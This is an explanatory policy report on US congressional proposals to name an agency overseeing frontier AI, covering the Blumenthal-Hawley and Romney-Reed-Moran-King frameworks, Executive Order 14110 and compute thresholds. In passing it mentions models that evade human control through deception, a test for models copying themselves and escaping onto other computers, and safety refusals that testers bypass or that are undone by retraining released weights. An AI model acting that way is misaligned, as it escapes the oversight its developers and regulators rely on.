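# Congressional proposals naming an agency to oversee frontier AI

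## What did Congress have to decide, and what could agencies already do?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. From 2023 on, several senators wanted a federal body to oversee the companies that build them, but disagreed on which one. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for a new licensing body in September 2023. Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published an outline in April 2024 that left the choice open. The resulting bill, S. 5616 of December 2024, would have given the job to the Department of Commerce. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would give it to the Department of Energy. Congress has passed none of these proposals.

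A law of this kind has to settle which models it covers, what the government may do about them, and which part of the government does it. The choice of agency doesn't determine how strict the rules are, although the proposals bundle these choices in a way that can suggest Commerce means light rules and a new agency means heavy ones. Congress could give Commerce the power to forbid a model's release, or create a new commission that only collects reports.

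The possible powers range from mild to severe. Under a notice duty, a developer must tell the government what it is training but can then continue. Under a testing duty, it must also let the government examine the model, but it may release the model whatever the examiners find. Under a licensing requirement, release is illegal until the government grants permission. Under a ban, the developer cannot get permission at all. "Pre-deployment review", a phrase that recurs in these debates, can mean either a test or a license, so a sponsor who uses it may or may not want the government to be able to block a release.

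### The candidate bodies in 2023

Two bureaus in the Commerce Department were candidates to oversee frontier AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards, which companies mostly adopt voluntarily. It had no power to compel AI developers to do anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls, so it had experience denying licenses, but only for goods and technology leaving the country. A company that released a model to American customers in 2023 did not need a license from BIS. The bureau's lesser-known power to make companies answer industry surveys, which it conducts for the military and other agencies, turned out to matter more for AI than its export licenses.

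The Department of Energy oversees the national laboratories, which own some of the fastest supercomputers in the world. It also includes the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile. Romney and his colleagues based their case for Energy on this expertise. In their outline, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), they argued that the department knew high-performance computing and had long handled classified information and "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. Classification law gave Energy authority over nuclear secrets, whoever held them, but no general right to inspect an AI model or delay its release.

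A new agency would have no powers until Congress created it, funded it and defined its authority. That is a drawback if speed matters, but an advantage if existing agencies' powers are a poor fit. Congress could also make the agency independent by placing it outside the cabinet departments, with leaders whom the President has traditionally been able to remove only for cause. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden set deadlines for the Commerce and Energy departments, but he excluded independent regulators from the order's definition of "agency" and in several places only encouraged them to act.

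### Executive Order 14110 and the 10^26 threshold

That order, number 14110, was the first to impose a duty specifically on frontier developers. An executive order can direct how agencies use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot create new powers over private companies. In this case, the President directed Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for keeping industry ready to supply national defense.

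Section 4.2, in the text of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that performs well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to report on:

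- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protect the training process against sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and possesses the model's weights (the parameters as a file, which a thief could copy) and how they guard them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do harm, and what the company did in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful.

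A definition based on dangerous capabilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order left Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied interim ones until it did. Under the interim conditions, the duty would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, were joined by fast enough networking, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations, though real training runs fall well short of the maximum and take longer.

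Section 4.2 of President Biden's order gives no reason for choosing 10^26. When BIS proposed permanent reporting rules in the Federal Register (2024), nearly a year after the order, it wrote that the threshold still exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" and estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The threshold was meant to cover the next generation of models, not the current one. Computing power is a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Developers can calculate it before training begins, which nobody can do for the capabilities themselves, but a smaller model that turned out to be good at designing pathogens would fall below the threshold. Biden told Commerce to update the conditions regularly, and the four senators who adopted his number in April 2024 also wanted it re-evaluated regularly. S. 5616 and S. 2938 then used the same number.

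BIS first used its power in January 2024, with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as building or planning such models. The rule it proposed that September would have made the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company planning a training run above the threshold within the next six months would notify BIS by email. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, plus 14 more to fix an incomplete reply. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, the company would have to confirm that it had nothing new to report. BIS would keep the answers confidential. It estimated the burden on all companies combined at 5,000 hours a year, which is small for firms of this size.

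People disagreed about whether the Defense Production Act authorized mandatory reporting on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on a clause that lets the President demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. It reasoned that makers of weapons, sensors and security software were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were, and whether an adversary could steal or sabotage them. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, replied that the Act is about producing and stockpiling tangible goods. She argues that presidents have used it properly for things like defense contracts and ventilators, but that requiring disclosures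 aimed at speculative future harms stretches it too far.

The clause on industry studies counts against that reading, and Mehra herself names it as the plausible source of the reporting duty. Her argument is stronger against the order's wider aims, such as preventing discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with defense supply. Even on its own reading of the Act, BIS was claiming only a power to ask questions. Its proposed rule contained no test that a model had to pass and no way to stop a release.

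Another part of Section 4.2 relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That part directed Commerce to propose know-your-customer rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines and to make their foreign resellers verify their customers' identities. Later proposals in Congress took up the idea of monitoring hardware as well as developers.

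President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). This also ended the instruction to collect reports. The list of revocations does not include the 2012 order that delegates Defense Production Act powers to Commerce, so a later president could probably order a similar survey, provided Congress keeps the Act in force. For a senator who wanted lasting oversight, the revocation was a practical argument for a statute, because presidents had created and ended the only federal reporting duty written for frontier developers by executive order.

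### An institute without a statute

The government's main team for testing frontier models also began with Biden's executive order. Two days after he signed it, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced a U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST to develop standards and evaluate the most advanced models. The release cites the order as the reason for the institute and doesn't cite any act of Congress. A year later, the department reported that it had staffed the institute, signed research and testing agreements with leading AI companies, and completed its first pre-release test of a new model.

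Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after public release. But the arrangement did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The institute outlasted the order that had prompted it. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The center's role changed less than his language suggested. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said it would stay inside NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological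 or chemical weapons. It gained duties to assess foreign AI systems and to resist foreign regulation of American ones, but no power to compel developers to provide their models. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* (2025) lists subpoenas and access to models for safety evaluations among the powers the government might still need from Congress.

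FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted that Congress had still not formally authorized the center in June 2026, though several members have tried to do so. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

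The Congressional Research Service also mentions in passing that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Its brief names no legal basis for the step. Existing powers may therefore reach further in an emergency than the voluntary programs suggest, but a single intervention does not amount to a standing system with known rules.

### How a bill moves, and how it dies

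Only a statute can give an agency new powers over developers. After a senator introduces a bill, the Senate refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills stop there, because the chair decides which ones the committee takes up. If the committee takes up a bill, members may hold hearings and then meet to amend the text and vote on sending it to the full Senate. House bills also go through committee. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

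The Senate can pass a bill by simple majority, but for most legislation, 60 of the 100 senators must first vote to end debate. Parties rarely hold 60 seats. Democrats won a 56-seat majority in the November 2026 elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so even if they all vote together, they will need four Republicans for an ordinary bill. After debate on whether to take up a bill ends, the Senate may still have to consider amendments and vote on final passage. Both steps remained for a bill on energy permits and data centers that senators voted 73 to 25 to advance in November 2026, according to *Priorities and Prospects for AI Legislation in the New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The House must then pass identical text, and the President must sign it unless two thirds of each chamber override his veto.

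Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that hasn't passed by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced dies, however far it had got. A sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce the text under a new number and start over in committee. S. 5616 was introduced in December 2024, and that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

A framework is a published outline of what a law should contain. It has no bill number or statutory text, so no committee can vote on it. Senators use one to gather allies and comments before they commit to wording. A discussion draft has full legal text but has not yet been introduced. The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released for comment in June 2026, was nearly 270 pages long at that stage. Because a framework can leave questions open, Romney and his colleagues could list four possible oversight bodies without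 recommending one. Their bill had to specify who would receive a developer's notice and who could reject its application.

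## Why did Blumenthal and Hawley propose a new licensing body in 2023?

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license companies like his. Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee and Hawley was its senior Republican. ChatGPT was less than six months old, and the two senators were opening a series of hearings that they hoped would lead to a law. Altman testified alongside Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the prevailing approach to AI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows why a new agency appealed to several people in the room and that both future sponsors had doubts.

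### What the witnesses wanted

Altman was most specific when John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman said he would create an agency that licenses any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can revoke those licenses. He would also write safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He would have independent experts audit models against the standards.

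Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so broad a technology. Altman answered that he wanted licensing for later systems, as companies approached artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do), and not for the AI of 2023. Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked him where a law should draw the line. Altman said a threshold of computing power would be easiest, though it would have to change over time. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which is harder to write but more accurate. He gave two examples off the cuff: a model that can manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, and one that can help create new biological agents.

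Marcus wanted a bigger agency with a wider remit. He said the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and others could each respond in some ways, but the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organization. He argued that the risks were so numerous and the field moved so fast that somebody had to follow it full time and coordinate the rest of the government. His model was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer would have to persuade outside scientists that its product's benefits outweighed its harms before the product reached something like 100 million people, whereas Altman's scheme would require it to pass set tests. Marcus's agency would also monitor products after release and could order a recall.

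Montgomery disagreed with both. When Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the country should have an agency for AI, she said she did not think so. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous ones, and to rely on existing regulators so that new rules would not have to wait. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators were short of money and lacked many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Later Cory Booker of New Jersey asked whether she could at least imagine the need for a nimble monitoring agency in addition to them, and she said "absolutely". By the end of the morning, she was closer to wanting Congress to use existing agencies first than to opposing a new one.

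Senators from both parties spoke in favor of an agency. The law firm Pillsbury counted Graham, a Republican, and three Democrats, Booker, Richard Durbin and Peter Welch. Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an agency for AI that was "more nimble and smarter than Congress". Nobody in the oral testimony suggested the departments of Commerce or Energy, which later bills would choose.

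Hawley was skeptical of an agency. He said one might work, but that for a hundred years industries had usually ended up controlling the agencies meant to watch them. He suggested a new federal right for people to sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for instance on misinformation produced in bulk. Hawley thought the threat of being sued would change companies' behavior well before any verdict. The headline of his office's account of the hearing, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), mentions election integrity and company liability, but no agency.

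Blumenthal had spent most of his career in enforcement, including 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general. He warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise. He could think of five failures in government regulation for every success.

### What the framework would have required

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified at the second hearing, on 25 July (Digital Watch, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, 2023). On 8 September, Blumenthal and Hawley announced their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, a one-page document published by Blumenthal's office. Its first item is a licensing regime run by an "independent oversight body".

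Developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", of which the senators gave GPT-4 as an example, would have to register with that body, as would developers of models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition. The first group is wider than the one Altman had described, because GPT-4 was already on the market and he had wanted licensing for later models. The second group resembles what Montgomery had asked for, because the rules apply based on how a model is used, however simple the technology.

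To get a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs. The senators named them without describing them, but in their usual sense they are:

- risk management, meaning a routine for finding and reducing the dangers of a model;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, meaning control over what data the company collects and trains on, and how it handles them;
- reporting of adverse incidents, as when a model causes harm or fails badly.

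The company would also register information about its models, and the body could audit companies that applied for a license. A company would qualify for a license by having the right procedures. The document does not require a model to pass a test, as Altman had proposed, or a developer to show that benefits outweigh harms, as Marcus had proposed. The body might have added such requirements later, if Congress had allowed it.

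The senators wanted the licensing body to cooperate with other enforcers, and they wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. Both men had held that office, and Blumenthal told the September hearing that they had "a deep and abiding affection" for its enforcement powers. Alongside the agency, the framework included Hawley's alternative to one, which was to let people harmed by AI sue. Congress would make clear that AI companies were not protected by Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

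The body would run a public database where consumers and researchers could look up AI models and significant incidents. It would also monitor the technology and report on its economic effects, including those on jobs, which Blumenthal had in May called his biggest nightmare. Its staff would be subject to "strong conflict of interest rules" meant to guard against regulatory capture and the movement of people between the agency and the companies it regulates.

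The new body would not be responsible for everything on the rest of the page, which covers controls on exporting advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries, watermarks on deepfakes, notice to people when AI makes decisions about them, and strict limits on generative AI involving children.

### What it left open

The framework does not specify what form the oversight body would take. It could be a commission with members from both parties, an agency with a single director, or an office inside a larger independent agency. Blumenthal treated this as a detail. "There are a lot of different names we could call that entity," he said at the September hearing, and he mentioned that Connecticut had an Office of Artificial Intelligence (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). The framework also does not specify a budget, staff size or source of funding, although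 Blumenthal had said in May that an agency without resources would fail.

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework sets no compute threshold for licensing. President Biden's order, with its figure of 10^26 operations, came seven weeks later, and the framework offers only the example of GPT-4 to show which models would need a license. A company with a model somewhat weaker than GPT-4, or one that had adapted another company's model, could not have told from the text whether it needed one.

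The framework does not say on what grounds the body could deny or withdraw a license, which is the omission that matters most for how strict the scheme would be. It also sets no deadline for decisions, provides no appeal and specifies no penalty for operating without a license. It is unclear whether the license would cover a company or each of its releases. The text refers to companies seeking licenses, which suggests that a developer would qualify once and then release what it liked. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, read it more strictly. He told the September hearing that a license was like a driver's license, and that a company could not make "the model or the application available until you pass through that gate". If he was right, the government could have blocked a particular release without acting against the company as a whole, which it would have had to do if the license covered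 only the company.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that endorsed the framework, suggested some of the missing detail in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023). It asked for specific criteria in the eventual bill and for thresholds that the licensing body could adjust as training methods became more efficient. It also wanted a fast track for systems that clearly posed no catastrophic risk, such as fraud detection software. For the most powerful models, it proposed that the body examine the technical safeguards, the security of the model against theft, and what the developer had learned about dangerous abilities such as designing bioweapons or writing malware. These additions would have brought the scheme closer to a review of each model.

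### The sponsors' reasons

Both senators pointed mainly to Congress's handling of social media. Congress passed Section 230 when the industry was young and, in their view, then failed to act as harms appeared. Hawley told the September hearing that Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", and that this had damaged children's mental health and elections. Blumenthal warned that AI would be harder to contain than social media if Congress waited again. They wanted licensing as well as lawsuits because lawsuits come only after the harm.

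It does not explain why the licensing authority had to be new. Blumenthal came closer to answering this when he responded to colleagues who thought existing laws were enough. He said that the country has rules on airline and drug safety, and nobody concludes that it can do without rules on medical devices or cars. The comparison supports new rules better than it supports a new agency. Congress created a separate agency for car safety, but it gave medical devices to the FDA, which already regulated drugs.

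His other reasons more clearly support a specialized body. AI would go into cars, aircraft and toys, each with its own regulator, and he wanted one entity that could draw on those regulators' rules, adapt them and write new ones for harms they didn't cover. He also said in May that Congress does not always keep pace with technology, and that this might be a reason for an agency. But an existing agency with the power to write rules could also help with speed. A new body would add expertise, because AI would be its main business, and some distance from industry.

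Hawley's warning about capture presumably lies behind the conflict-of-interest rules. But a strict rule on past employers or shareholdings would have made it harder to recruit the scientists Blumenthal wanted. He said in May that they should be as good as the companies' scientists, and in 2023 many people that good worked for the companies. Kennedy faced the same difficulty when he asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he was proposing. Altman said he loved his current job, but offered to send recommendations of people who could do it. The framework also guards against dependence on the industry by letting private plaintiffs, and state attorneys general if Congress included them, take a company to court even if the body went easy on it.

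### Objections and replies

Companies rarely ask for regulation, and Durbin said in May that he could not recall another case. One explanation is that a license keeps competitors out. Marcus warned the senators that regulation could be for show, changing nothing except that "only the big players" could carry the burden. Altman raised the same concern, saying that OpenAI could handle rules that a smaller company could not. He proposed a high threshold, so that stricter rules would apply to OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups and researchers worked under lighter rules. He saw some advantage in having so few companies at the frontier, since the government would have fewer to watch.

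That reply works for a scheme with a high threshold, but the framework has no threshold. The framework also covers high-risk uses, where the developer may be a small firm selling a single product. Conflict-of-interest rules limit who works for the regulator but don't reduce the cost of four compliance programs. A bill could have met the objection with exemptions and a clear cutoff, but small firms had reason to worry until someone wrote one.

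Open models raised a harder problem because their developers publish the weights, which anyone can then download, alter and run. A company that offers its model only through its own website can report incidents and withdraw the product, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them and may never learn what people do with the copies. A licensing body that insisted on the four programs for every later use might therefore have made open release of a large model impossible without banning it. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the September hearing that AI software can travel anywhere "at the press of a button", that many foundational models were already open, and that no country controlled a chokepoint. He said American rules would not be effective without cooperation from other countries.

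Altman again pointed to the threshold, since he didn't want to slow down smaller-scale open-source work, though he conceded that a smaller model could still do great harm. For the largest models, the Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to ask developers which parts of a model they meant to share, and with whom, before they shared them. Altman and Dally contradicted each other on the chokepoint. In May, Altman had cited the chip supply chain and America's power over the leading companies as reasons the United States could set standards that others would have to follow. Dally's company made the chips and stood to lose sales from the export controls in the same framework, so his denial deserves some caution. But his point about models already in circulation still holds, because a license can only stop future releases.

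CSET, a technology and security research center at Georgetown University, had told Congress in June that a new agency to license AI software might be necessary. It responded to the framework by saying that Congress would first have to define safety, responsibility and harm, because otherwise nobody could say what a licensed company was supposed to prevent. Smith defended the framework's lack of detail, saying it "doesn't attempt to answer every question by design". Blumenthal said that he and Hawley had circulated it to get comments and had no pride of authorship. That is a fair reply for an outline, but it only postpones the problem, since the senators had left the difficult choices for the bill.

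Smith supported the license and an independent agency, but he thought it would be a mistake to expect one agency to handle everything. He argued that nobody would want to move drug approvals out of the FDA because a drug company had used AI, so the FDA and other agencies would need their own people who understood AI. Blumenthal accepted this. By September, the disagreement with Montgomery had narrowed to whether frontier models needed their own regulator, since everyone in these exchanges expected existing regulators to keep their fields. Hirono had pointed out the weakness of IBM's approach on that question in May. The same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a rule that covers only uses places few requirements on the model's developer.

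Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made the opposite criticism. He told the September hearing that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary but "half measures", which companies turn into box-checking while their business goes on as before. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a summary for the law firm's clients, he also testified that such measures give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough. He wanted duties of loyalty and care that companies could not contract out of, liability for defective design, and bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public spaces.

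Hartzog's criticism fits the licensing part of the framework closely, since its four conditions are all procedures. It fits the rest less well, because the senators also wanted to allow private lawsuits and to directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child abuse material and election interference. The framework would have licensed developers of facial recognition, while Hartzog wanted to ban its use in public spaces.

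### Two bills for digital commissions

Other senators had already introduced full bills to create new regulators for the technology industry. Welch told the May hearing that Congress had created commissions when the railroads and Wall Street ran out of control, and that it now needed to create one for social media and AI. Two days later, he and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, reintroduced their Digital Platform Commission Act, which would create a federal commission to regulate online platforms. In July, Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Under their bill, a company would need a license to operate a dominant platform and could lose it for repeated and serious misconduct. Graham had asked for something similar in May, an agency that could issue licenses and take them away.

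Neither bill was designed for frontier developers. A platform, in the ordinary sense, connects users with one another or with sellers. Altman had told the senators that ChatGPT was instead a "single-player experience" whose output spreads only when somebody posts it elsewhere. Bennet and Welch partly addressed this in 2023 by revising their definition of a platform to include services whose content comes mainly from algorithms. Their commission could therefore have written rules for a public chatbot, but it would have had a weaker claim to authority over a company that trained a powerful model and used it only internally.

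The Warren-Graham license depended on platform size, so it would have covered AI developers mostly incidentally. Google, Meta and Microsoft would probably have needed one because they ran very large platforms, while a young company with a more dangerous model and few users would not. Size is a sensible trigger if the worry is market power or harm to consumers, but it doesn't account for the risk a new model poses before anyone uses it. Neither bill would have required a developer to get permission to train or release a model, so the one-page framework was the most ambitious of the three on that point.

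### What became of the framework

Blumenthal wanted to move fast. He told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. At the September hearing, he said he hoped for legislation itself by then. The two senators introduced no bill in 2023 or 2024 to create the licensing body.

They pursued other parts of the framework separately. In June they had introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, an idea the framework later adopted. The bill is sometimes mistaken for the framework's first product, and Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, links its introduction to the September hearing. That December Hawley tried to get the Senate to pass it without a vote, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting. On the day of the September hearing Hawley also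 joined Amy Klobuchar, Susan Collins and Coons in a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content about candidates in federal elections.

In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced bills on two more items from their 2023 proposal. One, in July, would have let people sue companies that used their personal data or copyrighted work for AI without consent. The other, in October, would have barred AI companions for minors. None of these bills needed a new agency, because courts and existing enforcers could apply them. In September 2025 the two senators returned to federal control over the release of advanced models with S. 2938, which gave the role to the Department of Energy instead of a new body.

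## What did the Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework propose?

On 16 April 2024, four senators proposed a licensing scheme for AI models that did not yet exist. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent who sat with the Democrats. They attached a two-page outline of the scheme to a letter to the leaders of the Senate's bipartisan working group on AI. Their framework dealt only with the gravest dangers, whereas Blumenthal and Hawley's had ranged from deepfakes to export controls. It was the first framework in Congress with that focus, according to the Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024).

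The outline was a proposal that Congress never voted on. AGORA mistakenly lists it as "enacted" on the day the senators published it.

### Which models and which dangers

The framework would have covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose and broadly capable or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. The senators took this threshold from President Biden's executive order, but left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models. The framework would therefore not have covered a virus-design model trained with 10^25 operations, even though it lists bioengineering among the intended uses.

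The framework would require developers to guard against the use of their models to develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. In the letter published with the outline (U.S. Senate, 2024), the four senators acknowledged that experts also worry about disinformation, fraud, bias, privacy, elections and jobs, but they wanted other proposals to deal with those. They also left out radiological weapons and models that evade human control, both of which the executive order had included. Omitting radiological weapons was odd because the letter cites a study in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb.

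Most of the letter is evidence that the four risks are real, with 28 footnotes citing agencies, hearings and studies. It quotes Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who told the Senate energy committee in September 2023 that a small group with powerful enough AI tools could secretly develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. The senators conceded that a dedicated person, especially one with some expertise, could already find much of the dangerous information online, but they worried about a single tool that would gather it and explain it to a non-expert who types simple questions. They presented this as something later models might do, and cited testimony that the government might lack the legal authority to respond if such a model appeared.

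### Three points of control

The oversight body would first learn about a frontier model from the companies that supply the computing power. Anyone selling or renting out a large amount of hardware for AI development would have to report big purchases or heavy use, and to know and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones. The senators suggested using the executive order's figure for what counts as large. Suppliers would report on domestic customers as well, whereas the order's customer checks covered only foreigners, so the government might still learn of a large training run that a developer did not disclose.

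The developer would then have to notify the oversight body before starting to train a frontier model, but the outline does not require it to get permission. During development, the company would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to keep the model from being stolen or leaked early. The senators wrote only that the company "could be required" to report the steps it had taken.

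A developer would need a separate license for each model before releasing it. Blumenthal and Hawley's page had left unclear whether each model would need its own. The oversight body would evaluate only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so a model could not lose its license for being biased or bad for children. A company that kept a model for its own use would apparently not need a license, since only release triggers the requirement.

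The license would come in tiers that determine how widely the developer could share the model. In the senators' examples, the government could license a low-risk model for open-source deployment and limit a riskier one to vetted customers or some restricted form of public use. The scheme would have allowed open release but made it the hardest permission to get. That makes sense, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

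The outline does not define low risk, and the definition matters a great deal for open models. In comments to Romney's office, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2024), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, recommended that the government treat a model with public weights as if it had no safety fine-tuning. Developers often make a model refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it, which means giving it some extra training at the end, but anyone who has the weights can undo this quickly and cheaply with more training. If the oversight body had followed the institute's advice, a model that could explain how to make a pathogen but had been trained to refuse might have qualified for limited release but not for open release.

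Safeguards on closed models are not secure either. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Daniel Christman, a co-founder of the AI security firm Cranium, said testers and malicious users had repeatedly bypassed them. The outline gives no guidance on what "sufficient" means, so an evaluator would have had to decide how much bypassing was tolerable. It also sets no deadline for the evaluation and no penalty for releasing a model without a license.

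### Four possible homes for the oversight body

The senators listed four options for who would run all this, each with a short justification:

- a new coordinating body made up of several agencies, which would draw on each agency's specialists and keep the main departments in communication;
- the Department of Commerce, which could use NIST and BIS;
- the Department of Energy, for its supercomputing expertise, its national laboratories and its long experience with secrets and national security;
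- a new agency, because frontier models pose novel risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

The entry for Commerce gives almost no reason for choosing the department. It names two bureaus but doesn't explain that NIST could develop the evaluations while BIS handled licenses and customer checks. The entry for Energy makes the fullest case, based on the department's knowledge and its ability to keep secrets, but doesn't mention any experience regulating private technology companies.

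The framework modeled the coordinating body on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, along with some smaller investments and property deals, for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its members include the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce and Energy. The companies file the details of a deal, and each member reviews it from the perspective of its own field within fixed time limits. The committee can then clear the deal or negotiate conditions, such as keeping the foreign owner away from sensitive data. If no conditions would remove the risk, it can refer the deal to the President, who can prohibit it.

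An AI committee built on this pattern might have asked Energy to assess nuclear risks and Homeland Security to assess cyber risks before members agreed on a license. Conditions on a deal are also a fair precedent for tiers of release. But the senators did not say who would chair the committee or whether it could refuse a license without asking the President. Commerce and Energy would presumably both have had seats, so this option was partly a way to avoid choosing between them.

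Whichever option Congress chose, the senators wanted the oversight body staffed by skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security whom other agencies could lend. This makes the choice matter somewhat less, because Commerce could borrow Energy's nuclear experts and a new agency could borrow from both departments. The body would also study new risks and report to Congress on whether the framework still fit the technology.

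### Why they left the choice open

None of the four senators gave a reason for leaving the choice open, either in the letter or in their statements that day. Romney called the whole proposal a "starting point for discussion", and Moran said they had written it to begin one. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* gave an email address for public responses, due by 17 May. The senators wrote in the letter that they would need feedback from experts and industry to produce something that could become law.

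Romney's earlier remarks suggest that he had not made up his mind. On 19 September 2023, he was the senior Republican at a hearing on emerging threats chaired by Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. In the transcript of his remarks, published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs as *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*, he raised most of the ideas that later appeared in the outline. He talked about tracking powerful chips, having experts try to abuse a new model before its release, and creating an agency for AI. He doubted that senators could work out the safeguards themselves, since men of his age "can barely use our smart phone".

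He told the witnesses that if he were running a large company, he would first decide whom to put in charge and then let that person hire the experts. He asked them where the responsibility should go, wondering about the Department of Homeland Security, which he thought already had too much to do, and then about a new agency or department. Seven months later, he and his colleagues had settled what the body should do but not who should do it, though Homeland Security was no longer on the list. His questions are evidence about only one of the four senators, but they fit the letter, which reads like a real request for advice. Leaving the question open may also have made it easier for the four to agree, though none of them said so.

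### What people told the senators

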